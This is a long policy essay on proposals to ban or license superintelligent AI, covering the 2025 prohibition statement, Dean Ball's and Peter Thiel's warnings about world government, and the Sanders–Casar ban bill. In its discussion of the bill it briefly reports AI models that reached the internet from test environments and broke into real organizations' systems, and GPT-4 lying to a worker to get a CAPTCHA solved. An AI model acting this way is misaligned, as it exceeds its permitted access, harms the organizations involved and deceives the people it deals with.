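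At the end of June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government which partners were taking part. It released the model more widely in July, after the administration reportedly approved. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this was effectively licensing, because OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a product of its competitor Anthropic. The think tank leans left and is hostile to Trump, and it has no direct evidence of why OpenAI agreed. But companies tend to grant a government's requests after it shuts down a competitor's product.

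This arrangement is in some ways worse for civil liberties than the model bill Chilson attacked. That bill would have given developers written criteria, a decision within 60 days and a right of appeal. In August the administration reportedly completed the rules for its voluntary scheme but declined to publish them. The Center for American Progress points out that officials could secretly give the Republican Party early access to a new model and deny it to the Democrats, though it does not claim that they have done so. But the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk, so fear of retaliation is reasonable.

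The think tank wants Congress to grant a temporary, public power to hold back a model, subject to review by the courts. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would instead have the government license independent auditors and require the largest developers to hire one, according to her office's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the government, which could then issue an emergency order.

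## Why were the 2025 calls to prohibit superintelligence called authoritarian?

Critics thought governments would have to give one body control over the most powerful technology in the world to enforce such a prohibition or ever safely lift it. The best-known call, which the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025, proposes no such body and does not mention enforcement, so the critics were predicting what carrying it out would require.

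### One sentence and two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a single sentence with a short preface, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and keep the technology under control, and "strong public buy-in". It does not say who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or whether the public that has to agree is American, Chinese or global. The fears listed in the preface include human extinction and the loss of freedom and civil liberties.

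By late July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures. Besides Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Bannon, the signatories included Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, a former chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders and the Pope's adviser on AI. The head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Rice and Bannon seem unlikely to share a hidden plan for world government, but it is unclear what kind of enforcement they would both accept.

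The signatories disagreed about whether the statement called for a ban. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it a "short, unequivocal call for a global ban". In the institute's press release, now online as *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Critics who took the statement to mean a worldwide ban therefore interpreted it as some of its supporters did.

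### Dean Ball's cartel

The most detailed criticism came from Dean Ball, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. According to Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Ball thought any actual policy based on the statement "would not feel nice to sign". As Zvi understood him, stopping everyone from building superintelligence would take a "global organization with essentially unchecked power". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with Ball and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

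Ball explained his reasoning in a debate with Max Tegmark, the institute's president, in *Superintelligence*, an episode carried by the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He argued that a ban would require a legal definition of superintelligence. Any definition that legislators could agree on would probably also cover systems that people want, such as one that had solved the open problems in mathematics and was better than any human at coding and legal reasoning. Ball expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it would necessarily be dangerous. He predicted that legislators would in practice allow the next big model and forbid the one after it.

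Someone would then have to find out whether the forbidden model was safe. Ball thought researchers could not do this by speculation and would have to build at least large parts of the model in a controlled setting. Under a ban, only a specially approved group could do that legally. He thought this group's monopoly, "perhaps a global governmental cartel of some kind", could be dangerous too.

Of critics' three claims about enforcement, this is the closest to the charge of world government. It differs from Matthew Barnett's version because Barnett worried about the power a government would need to stop everyone else, while Ball's argument in the debate is about the power of whoever is allowed to continue. Ball's opening statement did not mention military force or the surveillance of citizens.

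In an exchange that Zvi reprints, Ball also said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The idea of a ban "until proven safe" troubled him. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory, because he assumed the institute had added the conditions to win over people like Ball. But Ball's position is consistent with his argument, since a permanent ban would not need an approved group to build anything.

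### How well does the inference hold?

Ball is right that the definition is a problem. The statement's preface defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", while the press release says only "most" such tasks. An AI could meet the lower standard years before the higher one, so a law that used "most" might ban the AI mathematician and lawyer Ball hoped for.

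The claim that a ban would lead to a monopoly is weaker. Governments could approve several groups in different countries, and researchers can do a lot of safety work on weaker models that would stay legal. Smallpox is a partial precedent. Since the 1980s, only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have had international approval to keep the live virus, and the World Health Organization reviews their research. Neither has gained power over anyone by keeping it. But the virus is of little value to the laboratories, whereas the first group to control a superintelligence might be able to dominate everyone else, so Ball has good reason to ask who that group would be.

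The same question arises without a ban, however, because a company or government that won the race could hold the monopoly without a license. Zvi complained that Ball and Krishnan recognised only two options, building superintelligence as soon as possible or submitting to an all-powerful global organisation. He thought there were others, and that people could oppose the first without endorsing the second.

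### The signatories' replies

Scott Alexander defended the statement's vagueness, arguing that people can declare what they want, learn that many others want it too, and work out a plan afterwards. Tegmark compared the statement to the campaign against child labor, whose supporters called for a ban before anyone had legally defined "child" or "labor". Ball replied that child labor was much easier to restrict. Unlike a child labor ban, which protects a country's own children whatever its neighbors do, a ban on superintelligence in one country would not protect it from a superintelligence built abroad.

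The abolition of slavery, a comparison Ball was willing to accept, is a better guide. It began as a moral demand, and Britain used a good deal of coercion to enforce it but did not need a world government. After outlawing its own slave trade in 1807, Britain pressed other countries into treaties that let its navy search their ships. From 1845 it seized Brazilian slave ships without Brazil's consent.

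In the debate, Tegmark argued that a law need not define superintelligence. Companies would instead have to convince independent experts that a powerful system would not, for example, teach terrorists to make biological weapons or escape its owners' control. He compared this to the American rules for medicines and for nuclear reactors, whose builders must show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. He also cited thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, but wrongly said it had harmed over 100,000 American babies. American regulators had refused to approve the drug, and the country largely escaped the disaster. The true story supports Tegmark's argument better than his version does, because it shows a democracy preventing great harm by requiring evidence of safety in advance.

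Ball pointed out that Tegmark was now describing licensing rather than a ban. Ball expected the regulator of such a general technology to gain very broad authority. He thought industries threatened by AI would use that authority to block competition, perhaps through a rule that no model may cause job losses. That could well happen, but a national agency that protects incumbents is a much smaller danger than a global cartel. Tegmark's regulator would also need more power than his comparison to selling medicines suggests. A rule that applied only to sales would let a company build superintelligence for its own use, so officials would have to approve the training run too.

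Supporters also stress that they want to stop superintelligence, not AI in general. Zvi read the statement as covering only projects with a substantial chance of directly producing a superintelligence. He argued that a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development in the next few years, since its loudest opponents did not expect superintelligence that soon. This is a good reply to Krishnan, who according to Zvi does not expect even human-level AI soon. It is less effective against Ball, who expects AI to surpass people in many fields by about 2030. Ball puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast.

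The public consent condition seems to answer the charge of authoritarianism most directly. It would stop Ball's approved group from releasing a superintelligence that the public did not want, if anyone was strong enough to enforce it against the group. But the signatories ask for public consent to lift the ban, not to impose it, and a government that controls the press could manufacture consent to either. One of Zvi's readers doubted that any technology from fire to the cellphone had ever met both conditions for lifting the ban, and expected the ban to last more or less forever.

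The institute had some evidence that Americans wanted a ban. In a national poll it released with the statement, 64 percent said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that does not follow from the 5 percent figure, because someone can want regulation and still want the United States to develop superintelligence first.

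### The American position at the United Nations

On 24 September 2025, a month before the statement appeared, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. He warned that broad over-regulation encourages centralisation and makes people more likely to use AI for "tyranny and conquest". The transcript is in the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council*.

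Kratsios was responding to the UN General Assembly's recent creation of a scientific panel on AI and an annual discussion of AI governance, not to a proposed ban. Neither the panel nor the discussion can force a country to do anything. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that only the United States pushed back, and that Kratsios seemed sceptical even of voluntary agreements.

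His speech combined concerns about sovereignty, which is about who makes the rules, and individual liberty, which is about what any government may do to the people it rules. Protecting sovereignty does not necessarily protect liberty, since a fully sovereign state can read all its citizens' messages. A treaty can also limit sovereignty to protect individuals, as the European Convention on Human Rights does.

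Kratsios objected to international bodies mostly on grounds of sovereignty. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic commentary, likewise took him to mean that the UN would not dictate American policy. He raised individual liberty when he discussed how governments use AI. He warned that its misuse could reinforce political control, and promised that American security agencies would use it in line with the country's standards on privacy and civil liberties.

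Kratsios was clearer about this at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he told delegates that AI governance "must be local" and that putting their own people first did not mean accepting "a sacrifice of national self-determination". He again claimed that centralisation in the name of safety increases the danger of "tyrannical control" but did not explain how, though Ball's cartel is one possible explanation.

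Four months later, Kratsios's own government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic disabled both Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos, so Americans lost access too. This reduced American users' freedom somewhat without reducing U.S. sovereignty.

Taken literally, Kratsios's objection does not apply to every treaty. He praised "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen", and two governments could agree to stop building superintelligence without an international body. He would presumably still reject the MIRI draft, under which a Chinese inspector could veto a training run in Texas.

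### Lord Hunt and Andrea Miotti

During the week of the New Delhi summit, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour member of the House of Lords and former minister, urged the delegates to support a halt to superintelligence research. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he argued that even the countries leading an AI arms race had an interest in stopping, because they could lose control of their own military systems. He wanted Britain to lead the negotiations, and he favored targeted regulation of the most powerful models over sweeping rules. His precedents included a nuclear arms treaty of the 1980s, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98 percent of countries have ratified, and the treaty banning landmines.

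Hunt does not say how anyone would enforce the moratorium. His precedents suggest that enforcement need not threaten liberty, since chemical weapons inspectors have visited industrial sites thousands of times without creating a world government. But they give less reason to think a moratorium would work. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. It still does some good because each country that gives up mines makes someone safer, but a single country outside a superintelligence moratorium could make it worthless. Hunt's moratorium would therefore need to put more pressure on countries that don't join than the landmine treaty does.

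Andrea Miotti, who runs the non-profit ControlAI, called in Persuasion in June 2026 for the United States to ban superintelligence at home and negotiate an international agreement to do the same. Members would verify compliance by monitoring the chip supply chain and satellite images of large data centers. If a non-member tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation.

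Miotti addressed the charge of world government in September 2026 in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, published on the website of the British radio station LBC. He wrote that his plan "does not mean a global regulator". He wanted strong countries to ban superintelligence at home, make bilateral agreements with others and back those agreements with "credible deterrence". He also rejected a general slowdown and said that other AI was vital for defence, science and the economy.

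Miotti's plan avoids a world government on paper, but it still involves coercion, because the coalition would also be "making sure no one else builds it". Sanctions might not stop a determined country, and neither article explains what the coalition would do then. His measures are milder than Yudkowsky's airstrikes, but his goal allows no exceptions, and a government that took it seriously would be under great pressure to escalate.

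Miotti admits that within a few years, better algorithms and chips could make superintelligence so cheap to build that it couldn't be monitored, and he presents this as a reason to act quickly. But neither article proposes restricting research, so the coalition might eventually have to choose between giving up the ban and monitoring ordinary computers, as in any long halt.

### Critics with other objections

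Persuasion also published a rebuttal to Miotti by a veteran of the computer industry. He called the solutions that people like Miotti propose "unrealistic and ineffectual", but he did not call them tyrannical. He mainly objected that the danger is imaginary. He argued that intelligence is not a single quantity on which machines could overtake people, that self-improvement levels off as almost all processes do, and that there is no good reason to expect AI to develop its own goals. He also thought a ban could deprive people of tools against real threats, such as a universal vaccine against new viruses.

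This critic accepts strong regulation. He wants independent experts to "monitor, test, and approve" at least the more powerful AI systems, which is close to what Tegmark asked for in his debate with Ball. He and Tegmark disagree much more about whether superintelligence is a realistic danger than about how much power a regulator should have.

Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* argues that if governments outlaw superintelligence, only outlaws will develop it. It proposes building a good superintelligence first, which could watch for rogue AIs, neutralize them and "enforce global standards". Such a machine would need at least as much power as the global organisation Ball warned about, and voters could not remove it.

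## Why does Peter Thiel say fear of AI could produce a world state?

Peter Thiel thinks people who are frightened enough of AI will accept a world government in exchange for safety, and that this government would be a tyranny nobody could escape. Thiel is an American investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir. He puts the argument in religious terms and calls the coming tyrant, or the state itself, the Antichrist, but readers can assess most of the argument without accepting the religion.

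### How fear would lead to tyranny

In a 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution, Thiel discussed two old novels about the Antichrist, by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the English priest Robert Hugh Benson. He thought both had a plot hole, because the Antichrist wins over the world mainly by giving captivating speeches. Thiel's explanation was that he would win it over by "talking about Armageddon all the time", as quoted in Seen & Unseen. Armageddon is the site of the last battle in the Book of Revelation, but Thiel uses the word for any catastrophe that could end civilization. He cited *One World or None*, a 1946 film that presented a union of all nations as the answer to the atomic bomb.

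In June 2025 Thiel told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that one-world governance was "the default political solution" to dangers such as AI. Thiel's former colleague Lonsdale quotes the line in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. Thiel said a world government would control all the computers and log every keystroke, so that nobody could program a dangerous AI system.

He gave four lectures on the subject in San Francisco that autumn. They were private, but the Washington Post and other newspapers obtained recordings. AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025) summarised the Post's account, in which Thiel warned that people who want to limit technology could bring about global totalitarian rule. His political argument has four steps:

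1. Scientists and activists warn that AI, or some other technology, could kill everyone.
2. Frightened people accept a single global authority, because the danger could come from any country.
3. The authority stops science in the name of safety.
4. No rival state remains to shelter dissidents or fight the authority, so it can last indefinitely.

Matthew Barnett also fears a world government, though for secular reasons. He thinks a long AI halt would require one to enforce it, whereas Thiel thinks frightened people would welcome one.

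### The prophecy

Thiel defines the Antichrist as "an evil king or tyrant or anti-messiah who appears in the end times", in lectures quoted by The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror*. He relies heavily on a verse in St Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, which warns that sudden destruction will come when people say "peace and safety". He takes that phrase to be the Antichrist's slogan. According to Talking Points Memo's *A Gothic Telling of Peter Thiel’s Rivalry With the Antichrist* (2026), he applied it in Nashville to regulators such as the United Nations and the FDA.

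The second letter to the Thessalonians mentions something that holds back the forces of lawlessness. Theologians call it the *katechon*, Greek for "that which restrains". Thiel borrows much of his interpretation of it from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party. He thinks the United States is now the katechon, but concedes that a power too weak to become the Antichrist would probably be a poor katechon, and that America is the natural candidate for both roles. The problem exists even without the theology, since a country strong enough to prevent a world state might also be strong enough to found one.

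Thiel's prophecy adds two claims that do not follow from his political argument: that the world state is coming, perhaps soon, and that people who call for global safety rules serve evil, whether they know it or not. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objects that this ends the debate, since nobody can discuss AI regulation in good faith with servants of the Antichrist. Thiel's political argument does not depend on the prophecy. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) found the lectures "surprisingly libertarian" and treated them largely as a warning about government overreach.

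Thiel lectured again in Rome in March 2026 and in Nashville that autumn. In July he and Sam Wolfe, a researcher at his investment firm, published *The Pope and the Antichrist* in the religious journal First Things. Lichtenberg presented the essay as a portrait of the Antichrist as a technology regulator. But the long extracts in Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026) don't mention AI. They are about whether Pope Benedict XVI thought he was living at the end of time, and about Hans Küng, a Swiss theologian who wanted the world's religions to agree on a common ethic.

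### What Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote

In his first San Francisco lecture, Thiel said the Antichrist of the 21st century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like Eliezer Yudkowsky or the Swedish climate campaigner Greta Thunberg. Gizmodo, which reported the remark, noted that Thiel had once funded Yudkowsky. Thiel also counted Nick Bostrom among the "legionnaires of the Antichrist". Some headlines overstated this, since a legionnaire is only a follower. In another passage he called Thunberg "maybe sort of a type or a shadow", according to Relevant's *Peter Thiel Has Spent Three Years Lecturing on the Antichrist*.

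Yudkowsky wants a coalition of states, not a world government, to enforce a halt to large AI training runs. He has not called for an end to all science, though the draft treaty from his institute would also ban a great deal of AI research, which Thiel could fairly object to. Thiel is more accurate about the method, since Yudkowsky does ask people to accept global coercion because of a danger they cannot yet see.

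The description fits Bostrom less well. In a 2002 paper, he listed both a "misguided world government" that stops technological progress and a repressive global regime as existential risks. In 2008 he co-edited a book on global catastrophes that included a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan on the danger of lasting totalitarianism. Caplan argued, essentially as Thiel does in his fourth step, that a totalitarian world state would be unusually durable because its subjects would have no freer or richer country to compare it with.

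The New World's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist* quotes Thiel telling Douthat that people who talk about existential risks should perhaps also talk about the risk of a totalitarian world state. Bostrom had already been discussing that risk for more than twenty years. He has also argued that some inventions might make much stronger global governance necessary, so Thiel has reason to worry about where Bostrom's ideas could lead. But Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing often favors building superintelligence quickly, which is hard to reconcile with calling him a Luddite.

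### Has fear of a technology ever created a global authority?

Fear of a technology has created lasting international rules, but never an authority that could compel the great powers. The atomic bomb is the best test. In 1946, a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed an international body that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, inspect any country, and punish violators, with no country able to veto the punishment. Although people were terrified of the bomb and only one country had it, the Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was working. The agency that governments set up in 1957 inspects nuclear sites but cannot force a country to do anything.

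In the Douthat interview, Thiel offered different evidence, saying that the FDA in effect regulates medicines worldwide because other countries defer to it, and that the American nuclear regulator does the same for reactors. He said nobody could design a small modular reactor and simply build it in Argentina. Many countries do follow American regulators, but they can stop when they want to. Russia approved a Covid vaccine in August 2020 without waiting for the FDA or even for its own large trials. China builds reactors of its own design. Argentina began building a small reactor of its own design in 2014, under its own regulator, although the project stalled in 2024 when the government cut its funding.

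The most successful case is probably the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which bans chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has joined it, the ban has lasted for decades, and members restrict trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty. It did not lead to a world government. But AI would be much harder to give up, because companies soon had substitutes for the chemicals and no country could hope to dominate the others by continuing to use them.

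Fear has done far more to strengthen national governments than international bodies. After 1945 the American government kept atomic energy to itself, barring private companies from owning reactors until 1954. In 2020 many governments ordered people to stay at home because of Covid, and most people complied. The World Health Organization gained no power to give such orders, and in January 2026 the United States left it. The record supports Thiel's claim that frightened people will give up freedom to their own government, but gives much less support to his claim that governments will give up power to an international body.

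A few decades of history can't rule out a world state. An AI disaster that killed millions of people might change governments' minds as Hiroshima did not, and one such change would be enough for Thiel's argument to hold.

Thiel also sees warning signs already. In the San Francisco lectures, he complained that tax treaties and financial surveillance had made it difficult to hide one's money. Barnett drew the opposite lesson from the survival of tax havens. Thiel also thinks technological progress has largely stalled since about the time of the moon landing. If he is right, it stalled without a world government, so keeping the world's nearly 200 sovereign states independent may not protect science as well as he hopes.

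Thiel's objection to Pope Leo XIV is also hard to fit with the world-state argument. After the pope called in 2026 for stronger international oversight of AI, Thiel accused him of unintentionally serving China. According to Bug's *Thiel*, a Croatian report on his remarks at a conference in Aspen, he said the Chinese would ignore the pope while Americans might listen, so only one side would slow down. That worry is reasonable, and Thiel can fear a world state too. But a one-sided pause makes a world state less likely, because China would remain a powerful rival.

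### Replies from theologians

Most theologians who answered Thiel disputed his reading of scripture or of Pope Benedict. One, writing for USC Dornsife, points out that Paul never says what the restraining force is, so the text does not show that it is the United States. In *The Verge*, David Gibson of Fordham University called Thiel's outlook a fairly standard American evangelical one and said that Benedict was writing about the future of the Church, not a countdown to the end. Letters from Leo's *Peter Thiel Accuses Benedict XVI's Longtime Friend of Being the Antichrist* objects that Thiel's argument "cannot lose" because he treats the pope's silences as hints.

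These are good objections to the prophecy, but they don't affect the political argument, because someone could think Thiel misreads Paul and still fear a world government.

Avvenire, a newspaper owned by Italy's bishops, made a more political objection, arguing that Thiel's description of the Antichrist fits "anyone who places limits on unlimited progress" (Fortune, 2026). His use of the FDA as an example supports this complaint. The FDA is a national agency whose powers Congress can change, and a voter can want it to test medicines while opposing a world state. An argument that treats both as steps toward the same tyranny doesn't help anyone decide which AI rules are dangerous.

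### Replies from AI safety writers

Scott Alexander replied to earlier critics that global treaties usually fail long before they become dictatorships. His reply applies to Thiel too, and the history of atomic energy mostly supports it. Scher and colleagues instead weigh the authoritarian risk of their treaty against the danger of letting the AI race continue, which they consider greater.

Thiel describes the choice as "Antichrist or Armageddon?" If both dangers are real, he can't reject limits on AI merely by showing that they might lead to tyranny. He would also have to show that tyranny is likely enough, compared with an AI catastrophe, to justify the risk of going without limits. He doesn't estimate the probability of either in his argument.

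### Replies about Palantir

Many critics discuss Thiel more than his argument. Palantir sells data-analysis and surveillance tools to the American military, police forces and immigration authorities. Lichtenberg finds it too convenient that Thiel's Antichrist resembles everyone who might regulate his investments. Causeur's *L’Antéchrist, c’est les autres*, a French commentary, says Thiel is building the technological foundations of the system he claims to fear. Smiley (2026), in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, goes further and proposes Thiel as a leading candidate for the Antichrist because of his wealth, influence and technology for watching citizens.

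Thiel's financial interest in weak regulation is a good reason to check his claims about world government carefully, but they could still be true.

But the point about surveillance is more than a personal attack, because a government that already has powerful tools for watching its citizens could become tyrannical without a treaty, a world state or any fear of AI. Douthat raised a version of this concern with Thiel in 2025, suggesting that an Antichrist might use the tools Thiel was building. Thiel replied that he obviously didn't think he was doing that. In Aspen a year later, he denied that Palantir was close to the American "deep state" and said that powerful technology companies were healthy for the country because they kept power dispersed.

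Rival companies can limit a government's power, but much less so when they sell it surveillance software. The government would still have that software whether or not frontier training was halted.

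## Would a criminal ban on superintelligence give a government too much power?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, as drafted in September 2026, would probably give the government too much power. It would impose long prison sentences for building AI with loosely described abilities that some existing systems already seem to have. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the bill on 3 September and released its text on 23 September. A more tightly written ban could avoid much of the problem.

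### What the bill would forbid

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or that could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

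Three weeks earlier, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had set a lower threshold. It would have banned any system that could "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model the same day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals people at most intellectual work. Under the September summary, a prosecutor could have used Brockman's statement as evidence against OpenAI. The later wording is safer for the company because "exceeds" is harder to prove than "match", but neither version makes clear whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert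 in each field.

A second ban applies to AI that falls short of superintelligence. The bill lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one of them, including for a company's internal use. According to Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the six include the capacity to:

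- automate AI research or greatly accelerate it
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules and set up a way to review models. The pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. That threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 1047. The European Union's AI Act also uses 10^25, but developers who cross it can continue as long as they test the model and report on it.

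The length of the pause would depend on how fast the government worked. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and it took a year to open and another six months to get a director. A president could prolong the pause by leaving the department without staff or rules, or cut it short by approving weak rules within weeks.

After the pause, developers would submit their plans to the department before they began work and get its approval before they released a model to the public. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Anyone who broke the bans or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty". Under that penalty, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent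 AI*, the company would have to dissolve, lose its charter and permanently stop doing business.

### Would it outlaw AI already in use?

Del Schlangen argued in Reason in November 2026 that the bill would outlaw the AI that frontier companies are developing today. His main evidence was a press release in which the bill's sponsors said that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are abilities on the bill's list.

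The list comes from a press release, not a statute, so it is worth testing on a real system. Claude, Anthropic's family of models, probably doesn't meet the definition of superintelligence if the comparison is with experts, but it may have several of the precursor traits.

On research, Schlangen cites a November 2026 assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounted for most of the speed-up. By that estimate, AI alone had raised the pace by more than half. Lawyers could argue about whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research. Schlangen points out that the word "automate" has no such qualifier. Read literally, it could even cover the software that researchers have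 used for years to test model designs automatically, though a judge might take it to mean automating the whole process.

Claude also seems to have the hacking trait. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments run by other companies and got into the systems of real organizations without authorization.

The deception trait is broader still. In 2023, testers reported that GPT-4 had claimed to have poor eyesight to get a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it. If that counts as a capacity to deceive humans, models several generations old have it, as do many that people have downloaded to their own computers. Because the bill also forbids possession, those people could be breaking the law. Police enforce other possession laws without watching every computer, so the ban would not require mass surveillance, but it would give police a reason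 to search people's computers.

Schlangen is therefore probably right about frontier models, and the sponsors may not fully object. Casar said the bill "would immediately halt other dangerous AI capabilities", including AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. He also told reporters that it would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Both claims about the bill can be true only if companies can remove the forbidden abilities and keep the rest of the product. That may be feasible for help with weapons, where a company can leave some material out of the training data. It is much harder for AI research, because a model that writes good software can also write software for training AI.

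Casar publicly described a narrower ban. In a clip from Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, he defined superintelligence as AI so powerful that it "goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off". A law with that definition would not cover most present systems, including very capable ones that obey their operators. But an inspector could hardly test in advance whether an AI meets the definition, since the AI might hide its intentions.

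### Prison for recklessness

Schlangen's other complaints are about vagueness and intent. The bill mentions "recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, only once and never defines it. It defines a precursor as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. No one knows what leads to superintelligence, so the definition depends mostly on the six traits the bill lists. If a court treated those traits as mere examples, a developer could not know what else was illegal.

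American courts sometimes strike down criminal laws for being too vague. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes posing "a serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had no reliable way to decide which crimes qualified. Deciding what "could lead to" superintelligence is at least as speculative. The listed traits are more concrete, though "greatly accelerate" and "deceive" leave prosecutors a lot of discretion.

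The penalties also apply to people who break the law recklessly, without intending to. In American law, a person is generally reckless if he knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignores it. AI developers all know that a larger model may gain abilities they didn't plan and can't fully predict. A prosecutor could argue that anyone who trained one anyway was reckless.

There is a good reason to punish recklessness, however. If only deliberate violations were crimes, a company could protect itself by not testing its models too closely. People go to prison for killing someone through reckless driving, and few think this tyrannical. But drivers know what a collision is, and a researcher threatened with 20 years in prison for ignoring a risk should likewise know what it is a risk of. The bill often leaves that unclear.

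The corporate penalty raises a different problem, because it may be too severe to use. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice, and the firm collapsed. By the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, most of the firm's 28,000 American employees had left. Dissolving Google over one AI model would take away the email and maps that billions of people use, so a prosecutor would hesitate. An official who wanted a favor from the company could still use the threat.

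### How good is the nuclear comparison?

As the sponsors say, the 20-year maximum is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Federal law provides up to 20 years for helping a terrorist group's nuclear weapons program, and a harsher penalty of at least 25 years for making an atomic weapon without authority. A lighter sentence would be odd if superintelligence could kill everyone, as the sponsors fear.

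But those nuclear crimes require that a person acted knowingly. An atomic weapon is also easy to define, and nobody builds one by accident. The comparison justifies a long sentence for someone who sets out to build superintelligence in defiance of a ban, but it is a much weaker argument for applying the same maximum sentence to an engineer whose model turned out to be better at AI research than the company expected.

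Casar also defended the new department by comparing AI to nuclear weapons. In MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*, he argued that if the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic sign statements saying AI could become as dangerous as those weapons, the government should have an agency like the one it had for them. He rejected relying on auditors paid by the companies, and told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". Sanders dismissed the charge of alarmism, saying he would rather be called an alarmist than a grandfather "asleep at the wheel", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

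Some of the people the bill would regulate agree with its sponsors. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, lists among the endorsers Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for his employer. Scholz thought the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Endorsements from people who could themselves face prosecution are some evidence that the danger is real, but not that the bill is well drafted. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

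### A department that answers to the president

The fullest warning about political misuse came from the commentator Justin Haskins in The Blaze's *Bern notice*. Glenn Beck, who founded the conservative outlet, signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and Haskins accepts that advanced AI could threaten freedom and security. He wrote before the bill's text was released, but the text kept the powers he objected to.

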